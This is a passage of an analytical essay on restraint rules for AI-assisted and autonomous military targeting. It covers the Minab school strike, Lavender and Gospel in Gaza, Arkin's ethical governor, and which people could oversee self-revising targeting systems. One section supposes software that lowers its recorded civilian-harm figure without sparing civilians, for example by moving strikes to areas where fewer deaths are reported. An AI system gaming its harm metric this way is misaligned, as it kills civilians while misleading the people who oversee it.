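In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

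When only the preliminary findings were known, Just Security argued that relying on an outdated entry would fall well short of the intent that a war crime generally requires. It also said commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later reported weaken this defence somewhat, because officers who skip a check on old data are taking a known risk. But they may not have known that this particular entry was wrong.

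Bloomberg reported in October that the American report was nearly finished but that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the November elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November.

#### What part did AI play?

Central Command used Maven to identify and rank targets for the campaign, and the school was on the American target list. The underlying error was human. Staff had failed to correct a database entry before the software was used in this war. Outdated information can cause such a strike without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an old map.

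It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up the list, or only kept an old entry on it. A former official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

That was in March. In October, Bloomberg wrote that the unpublished report lists overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. If that is accurate, AI contributed to the strike, but a machine did not necessarily choose the school. Investigators may mean that officers trusted a recommendation without looking at the record behind it. Just Security had already suggested that software could give an old mistake a "false aura of analytical confidence". Nobody outside the government can tell what the investigators meant until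 the report comes out.

### Gaza and the number of civilians per strike

The most detailed accounts of software that generates targets, used alongside a numerical limit on civilian deaths, come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that roughly one in ten identifications was wrong.

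The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military issued an order on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had often had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five, and only rarely ten or more. The military partly tightened the limit that November. It acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

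A cap on expected deaths works as a restraint rule, meaning any limit that requires a person or machine to hold fire even when the law would permit an attack. Whether the law permitted attacks at these levels is disputed. People chose the number and raised it within hours. McChrystal had spent months persuading officers to hold back, whereas raising the cap immediately allowed officers to attack targets they previously had to leave alone. There could be a great many of these targets when software is producing long lists of suspects.

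The cap also depended on knowing how many people were in a house. The Times found that officers often relied on a crude estimate based on phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. If the estimate was too low, a strike could appear to be within the cap but kill far more people than it allowed.

### Software for sparing civilians

Despite staff cuts, the Center of Excellence has been using AI to protect civilians. It built a prototype assistant by adding its data on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform used across the Army. Staff can use the assistant to assess the civilian environment around a target. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time these assessments take by 97 percent. Several Army units have asked for access. The Center also used Maven to develop a tool that gives field commands more complete information about the civilians around them.

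The 97 percent figure measures speed in an exercise, and it is unclear whether the assessments were as accurate as the ones people wrote unaided. A quick assessment based on the old database entry would still have identified the school as a naval building.

Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski had proposed other protective uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 study for CNA. They looked at how past incidents had happened and where software might have helped. It could alert a crew that civilians had entered the area since the last check, or that the scene no longer matched the collateral damage estimate. It might detect that a crew had lost sight of a suspect's car and started following a similar one. It could also recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof. In each case, a person would still decide whether to fire.

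For fixed targets like the one in Minab, the useful task is the routine one of comparing old entries with new information. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. The military already had software for comparing satellite images, but Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally request it only after noticing something odd. Running it on every target before approval would mean the comparison no longer depended on a reviewer noticing a problem first.

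Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Such features also work only if a commander is willing to stop for an alert. Senior officers went ahead at Minab despite reported automated warnings of this kind.

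## Could a targeting system revise its own restraint rules?

People wrote all the restraint rules described so far, from McChrystal's directive to Israel's cap on civilian deaths. An automated targeting system would also need rules, written so that a computer can apply them. It could record its strikes and adjust those rules without waiting for a general to revise them. Whether this would protect anyone depends on which part of the rules it changes and how much of the harm it records.

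### A rule with two limits

A hypothetical drone searches a district for fighters and can attack without human approval. For each possible target, its software estimates p, the probability that the target is lawful, and h, the number of civilians the attack would kill or injure. The drone fires only if p is at least τ (tau) and h is at most κ (kappa). With τ at 0.95 and κ at 1, it would attack a lorry on an empty road that is 97 percent likely to carry fighters. It would not attack the same lorry outside a bakery if the software estimated that six customers would be killed or injured.

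The law requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack, so one fixed κ cannot replace the legal test. We assume that a separate legal check comes first and that τ and κ only restrict the drone further. There are then three ways to revise the rule.

One way to change when the drone fires is to correct the forecast. If the software assumed four people to a compound and the real average is nine, h rises for every compound and the drone holds fire more often, even though τ and κ haven't changed. Another way is to change a limit. Raising τ to 0.99 or cutting κ to zero makes the drone stricter with the same forecasts.

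A revision could also change what is counted. If h covers only people the blast hurts, a revision might add those who lose clean water because the bomb cut power to a pump. It could also change who counts as a civilian. ISAF's staff once presented a chart that counted only women and children, and software trained on those figures would predict no civilian harm from bombing a meeting of male farmers.

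In the 1970s, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct their actions to meet a fixed goal, from double-loop learning, in which they also question the goal. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets too cold but cannot assess whether the chosen temperature is sensible.

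Correcting the forecast is single-loop learning, and changing what is counted is usually double-loop. Moving a limit can be either. Suppose programmers tell the system to keep harmful strikes below 2 percent, and it lowers κ whenever the rate climbs above that. This is single-loop learning, like a thermostat's, even though the system is rewriting one of its own rules. Double-loop learning would mean asking why 2 percent is acceptable.

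### The 2009 directive in these terms

McChrystal's directive of July 2009 combined several changes, most of which fit the model.

| Change | Effect on the rule | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders weigh civilian deaths as harm to the mission | Adds a cost that the legal test leaves out | Changes what is counted |
| Troops may bomb or shell residential compounds only under prescribed conditions | Cuts κ sharply for one kind of place | Moves a limit |
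| Leaders "scrutinize and limit" air support where civilians are likely | Tightens κ by an amount left to each officer | Moves a limit |
| The self-defence exception applies only if no other option would work | Makes the patrol's alternatives, such as leaving, part of the decision | Changes what is counted |

None of these changes corrected a forecast. ISAF corrected its forecasts mostly through investigations and the tracking cell. The clearest case of a directive correcting one is Allen's 2011 presumption of civilian status, because his investigators had in effect found that p was too high.

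A drone with perfect forecasts could have followed the 2008 rules forever without accounting for the harm civilian deaths did to the mission, because those rules gave no weight to the anger of victims' relatives. Programmers could have supplied data on later insurgent attacks and set the software to minimise them. But Condra and colleagues found that the measured effect of each incident was small, so the software might have calculated that civilian deaths did the mission very little harm.

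### Arkin's governor and adaptor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built prototypes of two software components for armed robots with US Army funding. The first, the ethical governor, checks each attack before it happens against constraints that people write in advance. Course slides from Tufts University quote Arkin's requirement that these constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement and cover every situation the robot can distinguish.

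In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) gave each constraint a logical form that the computer can evaluate. When the robot's other software proposes an attack, the governor tests it against the constraints. The attack passes only if at least one constraint requires it, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of target, and none forbids it. The governor then looks for the weapon and release position that would carry out the attack with the least damage to the surroundings. If it has to intervene, it warns the operator which constraint was at risk and notifies the planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

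The governor only enforces limits. The second component, the ethical adaptor, revises them using a variable called guilt. Arkin explains in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that this variable follows a mathematical model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. The software forecasts the damage before a strike and receives an assessment of the actual damage afterwards. If the actual damage is unexpectedly high, guilt rises. As guilt passes each threshold, the adaptor switches off a class of weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the highest threshold, it switches off all weapons.

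In an invented example, a drone loses its bombs at a guilt score of 50, its missiles at 80 and its gun at 100. Each civilian death beyond the forecast adds 30 points. The drone forecasts no civilian deaths and bombs a lorry, but the assessment records two. Its score rises to 60 and it loses its bombs. A missile then kills one bystander the software had not forecast, which raises the score to 90, and the drone loses its missiles too. One more unexpected death would disable the gun, its only remaining weapon.

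People choose the thresholds, the guilt points for each death and the constraints the robot starts with. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, wrote that robots must keep to moral standards "however defined", which leaves the definition to someone else. The robot's guilt score does not fall during a mission, so the adaptor can only tighten the restrictions. This is a valuable safeguard because a bad damage report can leave the robot too permissive but cannot make it more permissive than when it took off. But a false report can also disable a weapon just when troops need it.

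Kevin LaGrandeur objected in IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* that such software activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. This is true, but ISAF also revised its orders after people had died. A stronger objection is that guilt responds only to unexpected deaths. If the drone forecasts 20 civilian deaths and 20 civilians die, guilt stays at zero. It also stays at zero if whoever assesses the strike records a carload of civilians as fighters. And when guilt does rise, the adaptor takes away a weapon without correcting the forecast, so the drone could repeat the mistake with a smaller missile.

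Arkin's group also wanted the robot's guilt level to rise when a person criticised it. That could give a villager some influence over the weapon, if anyone passed on his complaint. Arkin has reported results only from simulations.

### When the record is wrong

A more ambitious system could loosen its limits as well as tighten them. In an invented example, such a system carries out 1,000 strikes, and 120 of them harm civilians. Its record contains only 12 of the 120, because nobody visited the other sites. Programmers have set a tolerance of 2 percent.

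The recorded rate is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. Because that is below the tolerance, the system raises κ or lowers τ and starts attacking targets it used to spare, even though the true rate is 12 percent, six times the tolerance.

The system would also keep loosening its rules until the recorded rate of harmful strikes reached the 2 percent tolerance. If the record still included only one harmful strike in ten, the true rate would by then be 20 percent. In general, the true rate settles at the tolerance divided by the share of harmful strikes that are recorded. A share of one in ten is plausible, since journalists who visited strike sites in northern Iraq found civilian deaths roughly 30 times as often as the Coalition had acknowledged them.

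The missing cases also distort the forecasts. The 108 strikes whose harm went unrecorded enter the data as harmless, so about 11 percent of the 988 strikes labeled harmless are mislabeled. Software that learns from them will treat similar houses and vehicles as safe to attack. Mistaken identity distorts the forecasts most, because when staff log a family as fighters, the strike counts as a success and the software assigns a higher p to the next family that behaves the same way.

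More records of this quality would not help, because after 100,000 strikes the system would still calculate 1.2 percent, only with more confidence. Properly checking a small number of strikes would help a great deal. If investigators visited the sites of 50 of the 1,000 strikes, chosen at random, they would expect to find about six that had hurt civilians. Six in 50 is consistent with a true rate between about 4.5 and 24 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the tolerance, so the system should tighten its rules.

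Investigators can estimate the number of harmful strikes in places they cannot visit by comparing two lists. Suppose an outside monitoring group has recorded 60 harmful strikes, and six of those are among the 12 on the system's list. The group has found half of the system's cases. If it also found half of all harmful strikes, the total would be about 120. This method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a strike more likely to appear on the other, which is rarely true in war. A strike that kills 30 people tends to appear on both lists, while one that kills a single shepherd tends to appear on neither, so the estimate will probably be too low.

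### Refused strikes and clean records

The record also contains nothing about the strikes that the system refused. Suppose it refused 400 targets in the same period. If none of those strikes would have hurt civilians, the harm rate across all 1,400 targets would have been about 9 percent (120 in 1,400). If all of them would have, the rate would have been about 37 percent (520 in 1,400). Nobody could tell from the record whether the refusals prevented 400 harmful strikes, none, or some number in between.

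A bank similarly can't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can lend to a few of them and find out. An army may not bomb a few doubtful houses to learn who was inside, but it can watch them, as an ISAF patrol could wait outside a compound, and compare the forecast with the people who come out. Watching shows how accurate the forecast was, but not what any gunmen who escaped did the following month.

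The gap in the record makes both kinds of mistake hard to correct. If the system raises τ from 0.90 to 0.95 after a bad month, it stops getting results for targets between those values, so the record may never show that the new threshold is too strict. If it raises κ from 1 to 3, its record covers only strikes with a forecast of one casualty or fewer, and it has to extrapolate from those to estimate how accurate its higher forecasts are.

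A run of strikes without civilian harm is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each strike has a probability r of hurting civilians, the chance of n harmless strikes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. So after n harmless strikes, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

After 50 harmless strikes, for example, the true rate of harmful strikes could still be as high as 6 percent. It would take 150 harmless strikes in a row to show that the system was within its 2 percent tolerance, and 3,000 to show that its rate was below 0.1 percent. At the recent pace of American strikes in Somalia, about three a month, 150 strikes would take more than four years. At the pace of the first days of the Iran war, they would take about eight hours, which is too little time for anyone to check 150 sites. These figures assume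 that every harmful strike is recorded. If only one in ten is, the system needs 1,500 strikes without a recorded incident to show that it is within 2 percent.

Even a reliable rate would be a poor guide to rare disasters. If one strike in 1,000 brings down a house with a hundred people in the basement, the system has a 37 percent chance of getting through its first 1,000 strikes without destroying such a house.

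### Gamed figures, late reports and changed conditions

If engineers reward software for low recorded harm, it can reduce the recorded figure without sparing any civilians. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of strikes hurt civilians both in a town and in the hills around it. People in the town have phones and report three in ten harmful strikes, while those in the hills report one in 20. The recorded rates are then 3 percent and 0.5 percent. If the system's limit is a recorded rate of 2 percent, it becomes stricter in the town and looser in the hills, although civilians face the same danger in both. If it can also choose which targets to attack first, it can improve its figures by moving strikes to the hills, without anyone intending it. Staff whose careers depend on the figures could also deliberately lower them by rejecting more reports.

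The enemy can also exploit the system. False reports of dead civilians would make it tighten its limits, and fighters who work out that κ is 1 can keep two children in the yard to prevent a strike. ISAF kept its exact conditions for strikes secret to prevent such exploitation. A system that changes its limits after every incident would gradually reveal them to anyone who watched it closely.

Late reports cause a different error. Suppose 30 of 1,000 strikes in March will eventually be reported as harmful, or 3 percent, but only ten reports arrive before the system updates at the end of the month. The system calculates a rate of 1 percent, loosens its limits and carries out another 1,000 strikes before the other 20 reports arrive. Insurers face the same problem, so they estimate the claims that customers have yet to file. A targeting system could estimate missing reports in the same way if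 the delay stayed constant. But heavy fighting cuts phone lines and keeps investigators away, so reports arrive latest when strikes are most frequent.

Forecasts also go out of date. Software that has learned how many people live in a normal house will badly undercount the people inside once neighbours have moved into the basement, as they did at al-Jadida. Frequent updates help only if they include information about such moves.

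### The case for automation

People revised these rules slowly and applied them unevenly, so a machine could do better without being perfect. Arkin argues that armed robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, partly because a robot need not protect itself. A drone under fire from a compound can fly away or be sacrificed, so its κ can be much lower than a frightened patrol would tolerate. This advantage mostly disappears if the drone is there to protect a patrol.

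Software is also consistent. In Afghanistan, officers applied the same directive very differently. Identical drones would all apply the same τ, whatever the hour and whoever was on duty, and a commander could read its value instead of inferring it from his officers' behaviour. But if τ were wrong, every drone would make the same mistake.

Revisions could also be much faster. After the Kunduz strike, ISAF took eleven months to restrict air strikes on targets other than buildings. An engineer could send a new limit to every drone in an afternoon.

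The largest gain might come from changing what is counted, though one might expect machines to be weakest at this. Current language models can read thousands of pages of investigations, sort the incidents by cause and draft a new rule. A model could compare the casualty assessments that Khan obtained with morgue lists and reports from monitoring groups. It might find that displaced families were repeatedly in buildings that staff had listed as empty, and propose counting people who have fled nearby streets. It could then test the new rule on old strikes and report how many it would have stopped, and how many of those had killed civilians.

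So software can do at least part of what Argyris and Schön called double-loop learning, but it would still depend on people to gather the facts. Few of Khan's files record any attempt to identify causes, and the Army has stopped paying for the shared database that was supposed to hold such records. A model could list and request the facts missing from each file, but someone would have to find them.

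These points favour giving a system more freedom to make some changes than others. It could correct its forecasts often, provided people checked a random sample of strikes. It could tighten its limits by itself, as Arkin's adaptor does, with an exception for troops in danger. It could propose looser limits or new definitions of harm but not adopt them, because mistakes in the record push it towards attacking more people and hide the results.

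### What US policy requires when a weapon changes

US policy allows automated targeting systems. The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the rules to a November 2012 directive. The current text dates from January 2023 and was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep up with advances in AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Defense Department (also called the Department of War), still showed the 2023 version without changes on 13 August.

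The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, enough to put it outside the original approval.

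The directive does not define "substantially". If the officials had approved the imaginary drone for any κ from 0 to 2, raising κ from 1 to 2 would probably need no new approval. Raising it to 5 probably would, as would letting a drone approved for attacking vehicles attack houses. Forecast updates are harder to classify, because 50 small changes to the algorithm may make the drone behave very differently even if no single one was substantial.

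Smaller changes still require testing. The Department of Defense wants data from weapons in service, and tests after any further change to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools where feasible, and a weapon that enters a new operating state needs extra tests. Before fielding, the senior officials must also confirm three things:

- Someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures.
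- Engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
- Trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior approvals if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

A drone that revised its limits every week would strain this system. The Department of Defense (2025) acknowledged in a guidebook on testing AI that frequent changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to describe how a system's behaviour changes as it learns from new data. But the manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, or to generative AI, the kind that could draft new rules. The department plans to add both when it has mature ways to test them.

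Software that only recommends a new κ for an officer to approve can avoid the senior review, because the review covers only weapons that select and engage targets themselves. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a narrower update with tighter definitions.

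The tests and reviews mostly check whether a weapon does what its commanders intended. The directive counts civilian harm as an unintended engagement if it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully sets κ at 20, a drone that kills 20 civilians in a lawful strike has worked as designed. AI companies may also have less say in such limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Pentagon policy that requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under those terms, a vendor could not insist on a lower κ than the law requires.

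## Who would revise the rules if machines made the decisions?

In 2004 a US Army sniper team was scouting Taliban routes along Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when villagers spotted it. Soon a girl of five or six came along the trail, pretending to herd a couple of goats while she looked for the soldiers on behalf of Taliban fighters. Paul Scharre was on the team, and later led the group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons. He thought the law of war made the girl a lawful target, but nobody suggested shooting her, even when the team discussed the failed mission afterwards. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes his explanation that they "all knew it would have been wrong without needing to say it."

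The soldiers didn't need a written rule about child lookouts, but an automated targeting system would. If its programmers had not thought of such a child, somebody would have to notice the gap, work out what to change and have the power to change it.

### The argument from moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgment when people no longer practise it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to automated weapons in papers of 2013 and 2015. Extended to restraint rules, her argument runs as follows:

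1. Judging when to hold fire is a skill.
2. People learn it by making such judgments repeatedly, with good examples to follow and experts to correct them.
3. Automated weapons take those judgments away from soldiers and officers.
4. Armed forces therefore gradually run out of people who have the skill.
5. Seeing that a rule about holding fire is wrong takes the same skill.
6. So in the end nobody in the armed forces can tell when the rules need changing.

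Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that people would lose the skill but does not discuss who would rewrite the rules. She comes close when she argues that people who supervise automated systems need practice in making the kinds of decisions they can overrule, and have nowhere to get it once software makes all of those decisions. In the 2015 paper, which Hovd quotes, she asks what wisdom future supervisors could offer the machines.

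Approving the software's choices would give supervisors poor practice at making their own. Vallor expects them to have a fraction of a second for some decisions, or to watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once. Decision-support systems could have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) mentions a 2025 goal of 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. If twenty officers shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

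Vallor assumes for the sake of argument that machines make better decisions than soldiers. Even so, a rule can work well for years and then fail because the war has changed, as when displaced families move into basements that used to be empty.

There is little evidence that deskilling happens to officers. Vallor calls it an empirical question, since computers have also freed many office workers from filing to do harder work. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* observes that in other fields, automating a task reduces people's skill at it, and proposes to study whether moral skill declines too. Ringquist and Thompson, a retired and a serving US Army officer who teach at the Army's staff school, argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may lose judgment even if their decisions improve, but they reason from Aristotle and offer no measurements.

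The effect would also be slow to appear. McChrystal had served for more than 30 years when he took command of ISAF. An officer who starts in 2026 and learns the job with automated targeting would reach the same point in the late 2050s. Until then, some generals would still have learned without it.

### Can people learn this only in war?

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the claim that soldiers can learn military judgment only by fighting. One of his examples is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai in Vietnam. Thompson landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a Boy Scout, was active in his church and came from a Georgia family that denounced racism, so he probably developed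 much of his moral judgment before he went to war.

Hovd adds that if only war could teach this judgment, Congress would have no basis for overseeing the military, and most soldiers would see too little combat to learn it.

This is a good objection, and the record from Mosul and Raqqa also supports it. Officers there approved many strikes, but the people involved often never saw the findings about who had died. They had plenty of practice but little of the correction that Vallor thinks practice requires. An officer who spent a month studying old strikes with known outcomes might learn more. Vallor reasonably doubts that simulators can reproduce the moral weight of real decisions, but making real decisions without feedback is also a flawed way to learn.

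Still, Thompson was at My Lai and could see the bodies. If a man with the same upbringing had been at a distant headquarters, he might have known only the army's first report of a victory over enemy fighters. Thompson's upbringing may explain why he stepped in, but he also had to be close enough to see that something was wrong.

Hovd thinks the larger risk lies with institutions and their leaders. New technology can let an army do so much more of something that the people in charge no longer understand what they are doing. He cites the Obama administration's defence of drone strikes, which held that nothing about the aircraft itself was unlawful and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. In his view, the administration overlooked what the number of drones did to people living under them, and a pilot who judged each of his own strikes carefully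 could have overlooked it too.

On this account, it matters less whether individual officers keep the skill, as long as the institution keeps the knowledge in its procedures and specialist offices. But an institution can lose that knowledge without automation, as the US Defense Department did when it cut its civilian-protection staff in 2025.

### Noticing, interpreting and authorising

To revise a rule, someone has to notice the harm, someone has to work out why it happened, and someone has to authorise the change.

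In Afghanistan, villagers usually noticed civilian deaths first because they buried the dead. UN staff, the Afghan human rights commission and reporters then told people in power what the villagers knew. Soldiers and analysts did much of the interpreting. Soldiers could explain what they had seen and why they had mistaken a man with a shovel for a bomber, and analysts compared hundreds of such accounts. Generals authorised the new orders.

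If machines chose the targets, villagers and reporters would still notice deaths, but fewer soldiers would. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, so people inside the force knew that something had gone wrong. An automated system that misread the clothes would have recorded a successful strike.

Interpreting would become easier in one respect, because a drone could record the exact probability it assigned to a man being a fighter, and that record would be much more reliable than a soldier's memory of a firefight. But suppose the log gives a 96 percent probability that a man crouching by a road was burying a bomb, when he was clearing a ditch. Investigators could learn from the log why the drone fired, but to find out that it was wrong, they would have to ask the man's neighbours, or a soldier who had walked that road and seen farmers clear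 ditches every spring.

Generals could still authorise changes to the rules, but they would know less about what those changes would do. In 2009 a general could ask patrol leaders whether they could usually back away from a compound. If drones did the fighting, the general would have fewer patrol leaders to ask, and would hear fewer of the soldiers' complaints from which commanders learn that a rule is too strict.

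Deskilling therefore threatens interpretation and the judgment behind authorisation more than the ability to notice civilian deaths, because people without military training, such as a bereaved father, can notice them too.

### The generals of 2009 did not pull the triggers

McChrystal signed his directive within three weeks of taking command, though he was not calling in the air strikes himself. This suggests a general could supervise machines the same way, by looking at results and changing the orders.

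But McChrystal had decades of practice, and he relied on people with more recent experience of the fighting, such as Kolenda. When McChrystal asked how troops had known that a compound held no civilians, somebody could go and ask them.

Experience did not reliably give commanders the facts, however. Very experienced commanders, McChrystal among them, at first believed false reports about who had died, and Afghans had to correct them. Experience helped the commanders decide what to do once they accepted the facts.

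### Crash investigators do not fly the aircraft

Aviation poses a more serious challenge to the deskilling argument. Flying has become much safer partly because investigators study crashes of planes they were not flying. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board collects the wreckage, reads the flight recorders and interviews survivors. It is independent of the aviation regulator and can only recommend changes, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

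This shows that people can find out why a decision went wrong without making such decisions every day. Many investigators have flown, though, and they take advice from working pilots. Even so, an army could presumably train people to investigate automated strikes.

Investigating strikes would be harder than investigating crashes, where investigators usually have wreckage they can reach and a list of who was on board. A strike on a house may leave rubble in enemy territory and no record of who was inside. The Coalition did not visit such sites in Mosul. The military also controls the files, often investigates itself and can withhold its findings, as it has with the Minab school strike.

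Airlines and armies also have different motives for preventing fatal mistakes. An airline loses customers after a crash, and its pilots may die with the passengers. An army can kill a family by mistake without recording any loss of its own, especially if the family lives in a country where the army has no troops.

An automated weapon would at least produce a record like a flight recorder's. To use it, independent investigators would need a right to the data and access to the survivors.

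### Machines that can afford to wait

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target because it does not need to protect itself.

Having no troops nearby is an advantage for anyone who wants stricter rules, because the main complaint about McChrystal's limits was that they endangered troops. A commander could then forbid any strike expected to hurt a civilian, and the result would be that some drones were lost and some gunmen got away.

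Someone still has to set that stricter rule, and waiting helps only if the person or machine watching interprets the scene correctly. The Predator crew in the Uruzgan case were in no danger and watched for hours, yet they misjudged who was in the vehicles.

Distance also removes witnesses. Arkin accepts that distance can detach people from the consequences of their weapons, but he thinks robots could partly make up for this by monitoring everyone's conduct and reporting violations. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence that human witnesses are unreliable. In that survey, 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

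Those figures are disturbing, and a robot's video might well be better evidence than the silence of a loyal squad. But 40 percent of Marines did say they would report, and one such person in a squad is enough for the truth to come out. A robot records what its designers chose. It could more easily catch a soldier shooting a prisoner, a clear violation, than show that an entire category of lawful strikes was doing harm nobody had thought to measure.

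### Who could take over the work?

Whoever revises the rules needs to know what is going wrong, want to fix it, have access to the evidence and have the authority to change them, but none of the likely candidates meets all four requirements.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Motive | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising commanders | The campaign as a whole, but less about single strikes | Winning, and avoiding blame | Their own force's records | Can tighten rules for their own force |
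| Harm analysts | Patterns across many incidents | Finding causes is their job | Military files, but rarely the site | Can only recommend |
| Military lawyers | What the law permits | Keeping commanders within the law | The evidence for a target | Can only advise |
| Engineers | How the software makes its estimates | Meeting the customer's requirements | Code and logs, if the military shares them | Can change the software when told to |
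| Outside investigators | What happened on the ground | Protecting civilians | Survivors and sites, but few military files | None |
| Legislators | Mostly second-hand | Votes, which foreign victims do not have | Can demand files, but may wait months | Can pass laws and fund offices |
| AI systems that draft rules | Whatever is in the files | None beyond the goals people set | Whatever people connect | None, if people must approve |

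Commanders come closest to being able and willing to revise the rules. None of those Hegseth polled chose to abolish the civilian-protection programme, so commanders do not always lack the motive. In an automated war, their main limitation would be a lack of knowledge.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, people must judge whether attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore assess in advance every strike it might make, wherever and whenever it is active. If a drone will search a district for six hours, the commander has to consider when school lets out and whether a funeral might bring a crowd onto the road. This would keep commanders practising moral judgment, but they would learn much less from it if nobody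 told them afterwards what the drone had hit. The ICRC separately recommends after-action reviews for decision-support systems, which could supply some of that feedback.

The ICRC also objects to weapons that change how they function through machine learning after activation, if users can no longer predict what they will do. A weapon that rewrote its own limits in flight could easily be one of these. Arkin's adaptor would be easier to defend, since it can only take weapons away.

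Lawyers would have plenty of work under these rules, but they are badly placed to lead a revision because their main task is to say whether an attack is legal, and restraint is about whether to carry out attacks that are legal. A lawyer may think a lawful strike unwise, and a good commander would want to hear that, but the commander can ignore the advice without breaking any law.

Engineers would probably gain the most influence. Vallor notes that a US Air Force plan published in 2009 expected skills to move from the field to "technology development offices". Engineers might be the only people who could see that the software had started undercounting people in houses. But Vallor asks how they would acquire moral judgment about force, since reading ethics textbooks isn't enough. It is also unclear whether they would have the authority to revise the rules, since an engineer who quietly lowers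 a limit on civilian deaths is making military policy, even if the change is good.

Outside investigators are best at finding out what a weapon has done. In the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement, chief legal officer Cordula Droege said that over 160 years its delegates had seen "the actual results" of new weapons rather than the results their makers hoped for. She recalled that promoters of chemical weapons in the First World War had advertised them as more benign than artillery. The ICRC can often talk to both sides because it usually keeps its findings confidential, but this confidentiality limits the public pressure it can create. Reporters and human rights groups can publish what they find, but armies can shut them out more easily.

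Harm analysts could connect these findings with the military's own records, as they did in Afghanistan. An army could borrow from aviation by giving analysts the strike logs and requiring a named commander to answer their recommendations in writing by a deadline. The commander could still refuse, but would have to give a reason that a successor could read.

Legislators can make such a duty permanent, but an office created by law may still do little if Congress sets no minimum staff, as the 2022 law on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shows. Legislators may also pay less attention to automated wars. In 2010, soldiers' complaints about the rules reached senators quickly. A war without soldiers at risk would lead to fewer calls from constituents, whether the rules were too strict or too loose.

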